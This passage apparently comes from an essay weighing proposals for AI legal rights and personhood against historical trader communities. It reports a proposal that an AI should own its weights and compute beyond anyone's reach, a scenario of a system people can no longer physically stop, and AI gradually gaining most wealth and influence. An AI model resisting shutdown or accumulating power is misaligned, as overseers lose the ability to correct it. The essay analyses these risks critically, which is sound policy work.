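This suggests that repeated trade mainly protects people whom their partners cannot easily replace, and human workers might become easy to replace. Salib and Goldstein reply that people may remain better than AI at some valuable tasks. Even if they do not, they may keep a comparative advantage, so AI systems could gain by leaving some work to people and spending their own time on more valuable work. That is sound economics, but it does not guarantee that people would earn enough to live on. The brokers on the Gambia were useful to foreign merchants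 for generations, and their descendants still lost their wealth and standing.

The AXRP podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) raises the more immediate question of whether companies could profit from AI systems that had rights. A company would have less reason to spend billions on a system that could take its earnings elsewhere.

A smaller version of the idea might be easier to adopt. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) discusses a proposal by Greenblatt and Fish to offer AI systems such as Claude financial incentives to help with safety. This can work only if people can keep their promises to pay. Legal personhood would let a system own what it earned.

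*Against Coercion* (2026) goes much further and proposes that an AI system should own its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist, and that nobody should be able to take them away. For three centuries the lançados' hosts granted nothing comparable, letting them own goods but not land. On the Zambezi, where settlers received land, some of their families eventually ruled states. Two regions cannot prove that land made the difference, but they suggest that letting an AI system own money may be much safer than letting it own the data centre it runs on.

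Critics also worry that rights for AI would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers that the law already balances one party's rights against other people's safety. A court could allow a shutdown after a fair procedure, just as it can allow the state to restrict a person's freedom. This seems legally right, but a court order would be of little use against a system that people could no longer physically stop.

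Copying creates another legal problem. A coastal ruler knew which trader had committed an offence and which host was responsible for him, but if one copy of an AI system borrows money and another spends it, it is unclear which owes the debt. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* adds that even a single running copy may use servers in several countries. *How to Count AIs* (2026) is devoted to this question, and *Against Coercion* leaves it open. Until someone answers it, a court could not be sure whom to pay or punish.

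Even if all these contracts worked, AI systems might gradually end up with most of the wealth and influence. *How to Count AIs* replies that the profits from automation will go to someone in any case, that governments can tax and redistribute them, and that people can still vote and regulate AI. But James Cleveland attacked chiefs' towns over unpaid debts, and the chiefs' formal authority did not prevent it, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the vote.

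The history may be more useful for what it suggests about taxation. *How to Count AIs* argues that taxes may distort AI systems' behaviour less than people's, because the systems may have no clear sense of leisure and so no wish to work less. A regular wealth tax could limit the fortune of an owner that never died, as the rule on dead men's goods limited the traders' fortunes.
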